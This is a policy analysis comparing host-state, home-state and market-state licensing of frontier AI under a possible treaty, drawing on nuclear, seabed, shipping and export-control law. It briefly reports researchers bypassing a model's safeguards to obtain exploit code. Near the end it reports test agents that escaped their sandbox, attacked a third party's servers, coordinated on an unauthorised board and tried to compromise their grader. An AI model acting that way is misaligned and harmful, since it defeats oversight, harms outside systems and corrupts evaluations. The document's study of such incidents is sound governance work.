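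The convention's wording could also mislead drafters of an AI treaty. It covers land-based civil plants under a party's "jurisdiction", which for a fixed plant normally means the state where it stands. A notice from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, about a related compensation treaty makes the link to land explicit by referring to a state "having on its territory" an installation as the convention defines it. With AI, a state may have jurisdiction over training outside its territory, so a treaty that told each party to license training under its jurisdiction would let both A and B claim the pre-training run. The phrase in Scher and colleagues' draft has the same ambiguity. A treaty that adopts the host-state rule should say "on its territory".

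### A foreign developer renting a cluster

Suppose the developer from A rents 15,600 chips from a cloud company in B for ninety days, and its staff work from home in A. If B requires the developer to apply for the license, B can refuse permission but will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or property there. If B requires the cloud company to apply instead, B can punish it for violations, but the cloud company knows little about the model beyond how many chips the developer rents and for how long.

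Trager and colleagues would require the developer to have a license for itself and for the model. Data centers above a certain size, such as 1,000 chips, would have to refuse unlicensed projects and report customers who train frontier models. The state where the data center is located could then stop an unlicensed run through the data center's operator, which is within its reach. The reports would also help the state spot a developer that had split a run among several providers to keep each part small. The state could further require foreign developers to appoint a local representative who answers for them, as the EU's AI Act requires of general-purpose model developers based outside the EU.

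The harder problem is that a developer training on rented machines can move the run. If B suspends training after sixty days, the developer may copy the latest checkpoint and resume in another country. B would have to tell the other parties at once, and they would have to treat the resumed training as the same run and count the compute already used in B toward its total. Otherwise a suspension would delay the developer only until it found other machines.

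The cloud company's home government may also know about a training run. Belfield (2024) described US reporting duties for large computing jobs that foreign customers ran on machines owned by US companies. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those duties in January 2025. A treaty could revive these reports as a check on host countries, since a few US companies own much of the world's cloud capacity.

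### A host with few experts

Many countries with cheap power and land have very few officials who could judge an application for a frontier training run. Such a host might approve every application, or refuse every one and lose the investment, without judging any of them on its merits.

The international organization that Trager and colleagues propose could monitor firms directly for a state that asked it to. International staff would do the technical work, and the state would keep the power to impose penalties. This would cost small states much less than building their own agencies, and the organization could compare training runs across countries. However, a state that profited from light scrutiny would have little reason to ask, so a treaty might make outside monitoring compulsory for any host state whose regulator had failed a review.

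### Who authorises what in the Gulf

Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi, involves a foreign developer and a host country that badly wants the investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt data center within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, under a framework agreed between the U.S. and UAE governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its American partners include OpenAI and Oracle. Reuters put the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion and reported in September that the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026.

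The US government decides who may receive the chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 10 July, lets Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips without a US license. It also exempts eight named American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, and their subsidiaries. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are exempt until 6 April 2027, after which they must have become US companies or obtained new approval. EnterpriseAM notes that the rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. Other companies in the UAE still need a license for each purchase, or can ask to join the list and receive a decision within thirty days.

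Emirati authorities are responsible for the sites and their protection. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports that the government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, wants data centers secured as "sovereign assets", with protection covering every vendor that has remote access. The US rule sets no procedure for approving what anyone trains on the chips, and none of these accounts mentions an Emirati one. If OpenAI ran 10²⁶ FLOP of training there, both governments would have approved parts of the project, but apparently neither would have had to approve the run. OpenAI might not train there at all. Oracle's chairman has described the site mainly as a way to give Emirati agencies and businesses access to finished models.

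Under the host-state rule, the UAE would make the decision, and it has a great deal of money at stake. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's government and state investors, as well as talks about regional funds joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has already backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The national security adviser, who is the president's brother, controls G42. It is hard to see where the UAE would put a licensing authority separate enough from the industry's promoters to meet the nuclear convention's test.

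Emirati officials would still have reason to license carefully, because the country depends on American chips and a disaster at Stargate UAE could end the supply. But they would be careful about what worries the US government, which is not always what would worry the other parties to a treaty. Mondaq reports that under American chip rules, a business headquartered in China needs a US license for advanced chips even in the UAE.

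### Pre-training in one state, post-training in another

The standard case shows a defect in the simplest version of the host-state rule. If every party has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts only the operations on its own territory, neither B nor C requires a license, although the two runs together pass the threshold. This happens even though each state has correctly applied the treaty as it reads it and the developer has hidden nothing.

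To keep developers from avoiding a license by splitting training across countries, each host state can count the compute used for the whole model. It adds the compute the developer has already used or plans to use elsewhere to the compute for the training run on its own territory.

| What the states count | Total for B's decision | Total for C's decision | Who requires a license |
|---|---|---|---|
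| FLOP on their own soil | 6×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁵ | Neither |
| FLOP per model, post-training planned from the start | 1.1×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁶ | B and C, each for the run it hosts |
| FLOP per model, post-training decided later | 6×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁶ | C |

This works only if C can find out how much compute the developer used in B. The developer has a reason to understate the figure, and C has no access to B's machines, so the host states must share their figures. B would record the compute used and a digital fingerprint of the finished parameters, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. When the developer brings the parameters to C, C would look up the fingerprint and add B's figure. A developer could avoid a match by altering a few parameters, so C should treat a file with no matching record as being of unknown origin and refuse to let training continue until the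 developer explains how it made the file.

B would need to collect figures on training runs that may never require a license, so the parties would need a lower threshold for declarations, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If developers had to declare training of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a developer that wanted to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model without declaring anything would have to divide the work among at least eleven host states. Developers regard these totals as commercial secrets, so only licensing authorities should receive them.

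Another solution could be a separate license threshold for post-training. Scher and colleagues' draft sets its post-training limit at a tenth of its limit on other training. With the same ratio, a treaty with a license threshold of 10²⁶ would require a license for any post-training run above 10²⁵, and C could act on the 5×10²⁵ it observes without help from B. However, the rule would also cover developers who post-trained small models heavily, and C would still not know how the developer pre-trained the model. Sharing figures is better where hosts trust one another, but a separate threshold is a reasonable fallback where they don't.

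### One run across distant sites

So far each run has been in one place. Belfield conceded that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, would weaken his case. Distributed training is difficult because chips working on one model must keep combining the corrections that each has calculated. The pre-training run in B could be for a model with 500 billion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at 16 bits each. Sending a terabyte over a connection of 25 gigabits per second takes more than five minutes. A training step lasts only seconds, so if distant sites sent this much data after every step, their chips would be idle almost all the time.

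In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way around this, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before merging it with the others. If a step takes ten seconds, 500 steps take about 83 minutes, so a five-minute exchange becomes tolerable. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a method of this type to train INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6×10²² FLOP, or about 1/1,700 of 10²⁶.

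Google worked at a much larger scale but probably over shorter distances. According to its 2023 technical report on Gemini, it trained the largest version, Gemini Ultra, across several data centers, whose locations the report doesn't give. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, close to the size of the run in B. Google owned the machines and the fast network between them, which a developer renting from strangers in two countries would lack. Both examples are at least two years old, so they show only the minimum that developers can do now. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because separate machines can generate attempts at problems and send back only the results.

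Spreading chips across one country, as in the Emirati plan, leaves only one host state. If one run used chips in states B and C at the same time, either state could switch off its own part, but the developer could continue with the rest. Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster would at least let both states treat the run as one, because it covers chips "networked to perform workloads together" as well as chips in the same building. The treaty would still have to name one licensing state, perhaps the one with the largest planned share of the compute, and require the other to shut down its part if the license is refused or withdrawn.

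## Licensing by the developer's nationality

Under the home-state rule, a developer's state of nationality decides whether to license its training runs and releases, wherever they take place. In the standard case, where the developer is a national of A, A would license the pre-training in B, the post-training in C and the sale of the model in D.

The rule works well with a threshold that counts all the compute a developer uses for one model. A can ask the company about both runs and add up the compute, while B and C would have to exchange figures. If B suspends a run and the developer resumes it in another country, A is still responsible for it. A run that uses chips in two countries at once has one licensing state, so nobody has to work out which site does more of the computing.

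### Three tests of nationality

States use three main tests to decide a company's nationality. Under the incorporation test, a company belongs to the state under whose law it was formed. Under the seat test, it belongs to the state from which its directors and senior managers run it. Under the effective control test, it belongs to the state whose government or nationals can direct its decisions.

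Suppose the developer in the standard case is registered in A, as before, but its executives and researchers work in E, and an investment firm from F holds 60% of its voting shares.

| Test | Home state | What that state can reach | How the developer could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | A | The registered office and the company's legal existence | Form a new company elsewhere and transfer the business to it |
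| Main seat | E | Executives, staff, offices and records | Move the executives |
| Effective control | F | The majority shareholder | Sell shares or change the voting rights |

Only E could easily question the people who make the decisions. A could dissolve the company, but that is a drastic penalty for a late report, and A's officials might find no one at the registered office except a lawyer who forwards the mail.

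Alibaba, one of China's leading AI developers and the maker of the Qwen models, runs its business from Hangzhou, but its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. Under a pure incorporation test, its home state would be the United Kingdom if the UK had extended the treaty to the Cayman Islands. Otherwise, it would have no home state among the parties.

Anyone can at least look up where a developer is incorporated. The International Court of Justice relied on incorporation in 1970 in *Barcelona Traction*, a case about a Canadian company with an electricity business in Spain. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, who it said were mostly Belgian, and the court held that the right to claim for the company belonged to Canada. But the court was deciding which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. A licensing state has to supervise the company,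 and registration alone gives it little means of doing so.

Under the other tests, a developer may have no home state. Its executives may live in several countries and meet by video, so it has no obvious seat. If investors from five countries each hold 20% of the votes, none of them controls it. Effective control is therefore a poor test to use alone, but it can add a second home state to the one identified by another test.

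If the treaty let each party choose its own test, some developers would have two home states and others none. If X used incorporation and Y used the seat, a company incorporated in X but managed from Y would need a license from both. A company incorporated in Y but managed from X would need one from neither, because X would regard it as Y's company and Y would regard it as X's.

Even within its own export rules, the United States uses more than one test of a company's nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules class a company as foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States, whereas the restrictions on advanced chips depend on where a business has its headquarters. A single government can use both tests because its own officials resolve the conflicts, but parties to a treaty would need one definition.

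### What a home state can reach

A home state deals with the same company before, during and after training, whereas a host state loses its leverage over a developer when the training run ends. The home state could require new tests after each round of post-training, set rules for storing the parameters, and demand reports on how the company's staff use a model that it never releases. Its officials would also come to know the company, which would help them judge whether a safety plan is serious.

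The home state can also collect penalties more easily, because it can freeze the company's bank accounts if a fine goes unpaid. A license for the whole company, which the proposals of Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow, practically has to come from the home state, because no host state could see enough of the group's spending or internal procedures.

These advantages depend on the developer having its people and money in the home state, so they support using the seat test rather than incorporation. The home state also has a conflict of interest. Its government may be proud of its leading AI company, collect taxes from it and rely on it for defence, while much of the harm from a model it reviewed badly would fall on people abroad.

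Since A cannot inspect the data center in B, it also cannot independently check the developer's reports about a run there. For example, the developer could tell A that it plans a run of 9×10²⁵ FLOP, which needs no license, and then run 15,600 chips in B for 180 days. At the chip speed used in the European Commission's examples, that run would total 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. A does not have the cloud company's records, which would show that the reported figure was false.

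A treaty could deal with this by requiring host states to check licenses for the home state. B would refuse any large run unless the developer showed A's license or a ruling that it needed none, and would send A the number of chips and the dates. B would not have to judge whether the model was safe, which would help a host with few experts but leave it dependent on A's judgement.

### Two sponsors for a seabed miner

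The closest treaty precedent for licensing by nationality is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Companies may explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which the convention created. No state has territory there, so the convention uses nationality to make a state responsible for each company.

The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control* (2025), a paper for negotiators, reproduces the rule that an applicant's state of nationality must sponsor it, and that if another state party or its nationals effectively control the applicant, both states must. When companies from several states form a consortium, all of those states must sponsor the application.

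The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained the system in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The sponsoring state must use its own law to make the company comply with the convention. The Chamber added that no state has to sponsor a company just because the company has its nationality. The convention's drafters did not consider nationality or control enough to guarantee compliance, so they required a deliberate decision by the state. A frontier AI license would also be a deliberate decision by the state.

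The Chamber also concluded that developing countries have the same general duties as other sponsoring states, partly because companies from rich countries might otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to obtain easier regulation. It warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience". The double requirement guards against the same use of subsidiaries. If the developer in A set up a subsidiary in a lenient State G to do its training, both G and A would have to approve, because a company from A would control the subsidiary.

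In practice the second sponsor has often been missing. Nauru and Tonga each sponsor a subsidiary of The Metals Company, which has its head office in Vancouver, but Canada sponsors neither. In April 2025 an American subsidiary of the group applied for permission to mine under the law of the United States, which has not joined the convention. The group could thus look for a willing government by choosing which subsidiary would apply.

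The rule has been weak partly because the convention does not define effective control. Some read it as regulatory control, the power to make rules for the company. The state of registration always has that power, so this reading makes the second sponsor nearly redundant. The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control Working Group* (2025), a set of slides for the negotiators, points out that this reading cannot be right, because the convention also covers control by a state's nationals, and a private shareholder has no regulatory powers.

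The definition proposed in July 2025, more than thirty years after the convention came into force, would ask whether a foreign state or its national can make the company follow its instructions. An AI treaty that adopted such a test would have to decide what counts as evidence. A 60% shareholder would plainly pass. A 30% shareholder might pass if everyone else held tiny stakes. A fund with 10% and no board seat would fail, so the test would exclude most of the foreign investors in American developers.

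Copying the seabed rule exactly would also give an odd result for the invented group. A would sponsor the developer as its state of incorporation, and F as the state of its controlling shareholder, but E, which has all the executives and researchers, would have no role. An AI treaty should add the developer's seat as a criterion or use it instead of incorporation.

As ITLOS read the convention, a sponsoring state is liable only if its own failures lead to damage. A state that has adopted suitable laws and takes reasonable steps to enforce them is not liable for harm that the company causes anyway. Applied to AI, this rule would give A a reason to pass a proper statute, but would not make it pay whenever somebody misused a model that it had carefully reviewed. People harmed in D would then have to recover their losses from the developer, which might not have enough money after a disaster.

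### Ships and the sale of nationality

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define it. Many states run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, and a company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry.

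The genuine link requirement has done little to prevent this. In its 1999 ruling on the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states may not refuse to recognise a ship's flag because they find the link too weak. They can complain to the flag state, which must then investigate.

A shipowner who dislikes one registry's inspections can move to another without changing the ship's route, cargo or managers. Some open registries are still careful, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have had good inspection records in European ports. Shipowners pay for a flag that keeps their ships out of trouble, so a registry can sometimes compete for customers without being lax.

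Port inspections are the main answer to bad ship registries. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships against the international safety treaties, whatever their flag. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. The authorities publish a ranking of flags, inspect ships from the worst ones more often, and can bar a ship they have repeatedly detained.

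The flag state keeps some priority under the convention's pollution rules, which Manupatra Academy reproduces. When another state seeks penalties for a violation that a ship committed outside that state's territorial sea, it must suspend its case if the flag state opens its own within six months. It may continue if the violation caused it major damage or if the flag state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules.

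A treaty on AI could borrow this order of precedence. A would have the first chance to penalise its developer, and another party could step in if A had a record of doing nothing. But six months would be too long to leave a dangerous model in use, so the other party should be able to restrict it on its own territory in the meantime.

A state that hosts a data center is in a similar position to a port state, since a large training run has to take place somewhere. But ships keep returning to port every few weeks, whereas a model leaves the data center as a file and may never come back. Port inspectors can also see a corroded hull, while inspectors in B could check the license and the compute but would learn much less about the model itself.

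A developer can move its registration much more easily than its laboratories, so under an incorporation test, re-registering abroad would be the obvious way to avoid a strict licensing authority. American tax law has a rule that limits the tax benefit of such moves. When an American company moves its legal home by merging into a foreign one, the new parent still counts as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it, unless the group does substantial business in the new country. A treaty could similarly keep the old home state responsible for a relocated developer for as long as the developer's owners and main laboratories stayed the same.

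### Nationals who work abroad

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention prohibits. Each party must also extend its criminal law to prohibited activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons" who are its nationals. A chemist who makes nerve agent in a country with no law against it can therefore face prosecution at home.

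Article VII requires a party to extend its criminal law to what its individual nationals do overseas. The party may also cover its companies' overseas activities, but it does not have to. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, A would have to make it a crime for its engineers to work on an unlicensed run in C, but the company that employed them might not be criminally liable. Drafters who wanted to cover both would need to write "natural and legal persons".

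A rule on individuals would still help. An engineer who might face prosecution at home has a personal reason to ask whether the project has a license, and a developer that moved to a lenient state would find it harder to bring its staff. But unlike making nerve agent for use as a weapon, which is illegal for everyone, a training run may be lawful with permission. If a laboratory in A employs engineers of thirty nationalities, each of their governments could therefore claim a say over the run. The treaty should provide that a license from the responsible state protects everyone who works under it.

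### Export control

Governments can already use export controls to decide what foreigners may do with their companies' technology. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require a license to send an item abroad. It can also require one when the foreign buyer passes the item on to a third country or to someone else in the same country.

The regulations also apply within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An American laboratory that gave controlled design files to a Canadian engineer in California would need the same license as if it had sent them to Canada.

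Export controls formally apply to the item, so an American product stays under US export rules even when a foreign company holds it. But developers usually keep their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. If that access counts as an export, the developer's government decides who in the world may use the model, which has nearly the same effect as requiring a deployment license from the developer's home state.

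### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States tried licensing by the developer's nationality in June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

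On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company, effective immediately. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

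Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it shut down both models for all customers, including Americans.

| Date in 2026 | Action by the Commerce Department | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | License requirement for both models | All customers lost access |
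| 26 June | Exemption for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | A set of US organizations regained Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | License requirement lifted for both models | Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic had been discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with the government |

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's commentary, takes the government's side of the story from David Sacks, a former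 White House adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, the company had refused, and the method could make a cyber weapon work. Neither Anthropic nor Sacks was neutral, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations also lets officials require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

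Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had it. Harvard Law Review adds that a user of Fable 5 sees only the answers, not the parameters, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic had released the model's technology to that user. The government could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers.

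No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Those terms resemble license conditions, but officials negotiated them with one company and had published no standard that another developer could follow.

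The episode is strong evidence for the reach of the home-state rule. One letter to one company took a model away from users in every country within hours, which no host or market state could have done. The procedure was much weaker. Foreign governments whose hospitals or banks relied on Fable 5 had no formal way to object, and the only lawsuit had to go through an American court. A treaty could require the home state to give the other parties its reasons for suspending a model, and could make an emergency suspension lapse unless the licensing authority confirmed it after a hearing.

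Another problem with the letter was that it restricted users and employees by nationality. Anthropic could not sort its users that way. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the parameters alone would still have barred foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to repair the flaw. A license based on the developer's nationality would avoid both problems, since there is only one developer to identify.

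The government's power over foreign users depended on Anthropic holding the only working copies. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and a later order from the home state would not remove those copies. American export rules also exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely.

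## Licensing by place of deployment

Under the market-state rule, each state licenses the models offered on its territory, regardless of the developer's nationality or where it trained the model. In the standard case, D would decide whether the developer may sell access to its model in D. When the US government cut off Fable 5 in June, foreign customers had to accept a decision by the developer's home state. The market-state rule would give those customers' own governments the power to keep a model out, but D could not make a developer supply a model that A had suspended.

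### Offers, output and harm

A model can affect people in D in several ways. The developer may sell subscriptions there. A consultant in A may use the model to write a report for a bank in D, or a criminal in A may use it to attack a hospital in D. The effects principle might let D regulate all of this conduct, but only the sale gives D a workable basis for a license, because a license has to come before the activity, and a developer knows in advance where it plans to sell but not where each answer will end up. If the use of output in a country were enough to require a license, a developer that sold only in A could need one from every country to which its customers emailed the model's output.

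Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, shows how little a state can do when a company offers nothing on its territory. Its database includes photographs of Europeans that it copied from the internet. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying. Authorities in Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it too. Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so these authorities have almost nothing to seize and no sales to stop.

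### How existing laws reach foreign developers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. It also covers foreign companies when someone in the EU uses the output of their AI systems. This second rule concerns systems, the finished products built on models, so a developer does not take on the Act's duties for models just because someone in the EU uses a report written with its model.

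Even for systems, the reach of the output clause is uncertain. *The EU AI Act's Extra-Territorial Scope Part 2* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article does not mention intention. Suppose a consultancy outside the EU uses an AI system to write a report for a local client, who forwards it to someone in Paris without telling the consultancy. The article seems to cover the consultancy, but the preamble does not.

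For models, most cases depend on what counts as placing one on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count online access, downloads, cloud services, apps and copies that a developer installs on a customer's own machines. If a developer in A supplies its model to a company in B that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the developer is responsible for the model. If the developer clearly excluded the EU when it supplied the model, the company in B is responsible instead. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

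A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the Commission's AI Office. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission someone to question and an early warning of possible violations, but no access to the developer's money.

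The Commission's stronger power is to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its page *Article 93*, which reproduces the amended Act. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. A developer may still launch a model without waiting for approval.

South Korea's law has a wider reach on paper, since it applies to AI activities that affect the country's market or users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a local agent if it passes a trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily users in Korea. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, adds that Korean law treats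 the agent's violations as the foreign company's own.

The fine for failing to appoint an agent is at most 30 million won, about $21,000. That is 0.3% of AI revenue for a company just above the AI revenue threshold, and negligible for OpenAI. The ministry's power to order a company to suspend a dangerous service matters much more. The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year.

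New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires a local connection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes its scope as models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". California's law has no such clause. MultiState thinks the clause may protect the act in court, because American states may not unduly burden trade with one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the act more narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in New York. The wording that MultiState quotes would also cover a model trained in a New York data center and sold only in Japan, so under that wording New York claims jurisdiction as a host state as well as a market state.

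China comes closest to a market-state license. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but in practice officials review the model before the company opens it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported that 302 services had been filed by the end of 2024. It can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, which is a credible threat because China already filters foreign websites.

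| Law | Link to the developer | What the state can do if the developer has no assets there |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Require a representative, demand withdrawal, and impose fines that it may struggle to collect |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or Korean users | Require a representative above certain thresholds, and order the service to stop |
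| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Seek penalties, which courts elsewhere in the United States would normally enforce but foreign courts might not |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Block the service |

### Why the affected state should decide

The main argument for the market-state rule is that people should have a say, through their own government, over the risks a company exposes them to. A is under pressure to protect its developer's profits, and B wants the data center. Neither government answers to voters in D if a model there helps somebody make a weapon. The market state also decides at a better time than the host state, because a finished model exists by the time the developer wants to sell. D can test that model in its own languages and on attacks against the systems its power companies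 use.

D's leverage depends on the size of its market. Suppose the developer earns $20 billion a year and keeps half of it after running costs. A country that accounts for 5% of sales then contributes $500 million a year, while one that accounts for 0.1% contributes $10 million. If a national license costs $30 million a year in testing, staff and delay, the developer will pay for it in the larger country and leave the smaller one. Ten small countries that accepted a single license would together contribute $100 million, which is more than the license costs.

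Trager and colleagues would build this kind of leverage into their certification scheme by requiring states to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they could be certified. States normally have to coordinate to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under this scheme the restrictions would apply by default, so states would have to coordinate only if they wanted to avoid enforcing them.

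However, the developer's home state can put pressure on D. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. D may therefore have to weigh a model's dangers against its own car exports, which is a different choice from the one the argument from democracy assumes. A treaty could help by making it lawful to refuse a license under agreed criteria and committing the home state not to punish the refusal.

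### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through the market without a treaty. In her account, this takes a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and products that cost less to make in one version for the whole world than in several. When all five conditions hold, companies apply the EU's rules everywhere.

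AI meets the last condition only in part. The developer in the standard case would be unlikely to use 6×10²⁵ FLOP to train a model for Europe and the same amount to train another for everywhere else. EU requirements on how a developer trains a model or tests its parameters therefore tend to affect the model wherever it is deployed. But a developer can easily switch off a chatbot's memory feature in one country or delay a launch there, so requirements on the service may change little outside Europe.

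Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively expected parts of the AI Act to spread both through companies' products and through other countries' laws. They thought the spread through products was especially likely for the high-risk systems of large American companies. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected a more limited effect, because companies could adapt many systems for Europe alone.

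Both expected the EU's AI Act to have more influence abroad through products than through other countries copying the law, and events since have partly supported this. In 2025 most leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The initial list of signatories included no Chinese developers. Because a developer tests the same model for all its users, safety tests done for the code also protect users in Brazil. It is hard to say how many of those tests were done because of the EU, since several signatories had already published their own safety policies.

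Other legislatures have copied the EU less on frontier models. South Korea adopted a similar division of AI by risk but looked to the United States for its compute threshold, and New York and Illinois followed California. The EU has also relaxed parts of its own law. Article 2, as amended in 2026, lets the Commission limit some duties for high-risk products where other EU rules protect people equally well. A large market can evidently change how a developer prepares a model for sale there, but nothing in this record suggests that it can deter a developer from training one.

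### A model that nobody is selling

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their isolated environment. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

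About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in limited preview. No market state would have licensed the internal model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI was not offering it anywhere. A country with affected servers could have claimed jurisdiction over the harm, but only after the attack.

The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to cover such a model with rules that apply when a model is placed on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but that phrase suggests a deliberate trial, and OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside a closed environment. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, generally exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model, but says the most capable models "should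 always be subject to the relevant obligations". It also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens a company's European job applicants would therefore be covered, while one that helps engineers design its successor probably would not.

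The RAISE Act deals with internal use more directly. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the Act covers only models with some connection to New York, and a model developed and run entirely in California seems to have none.

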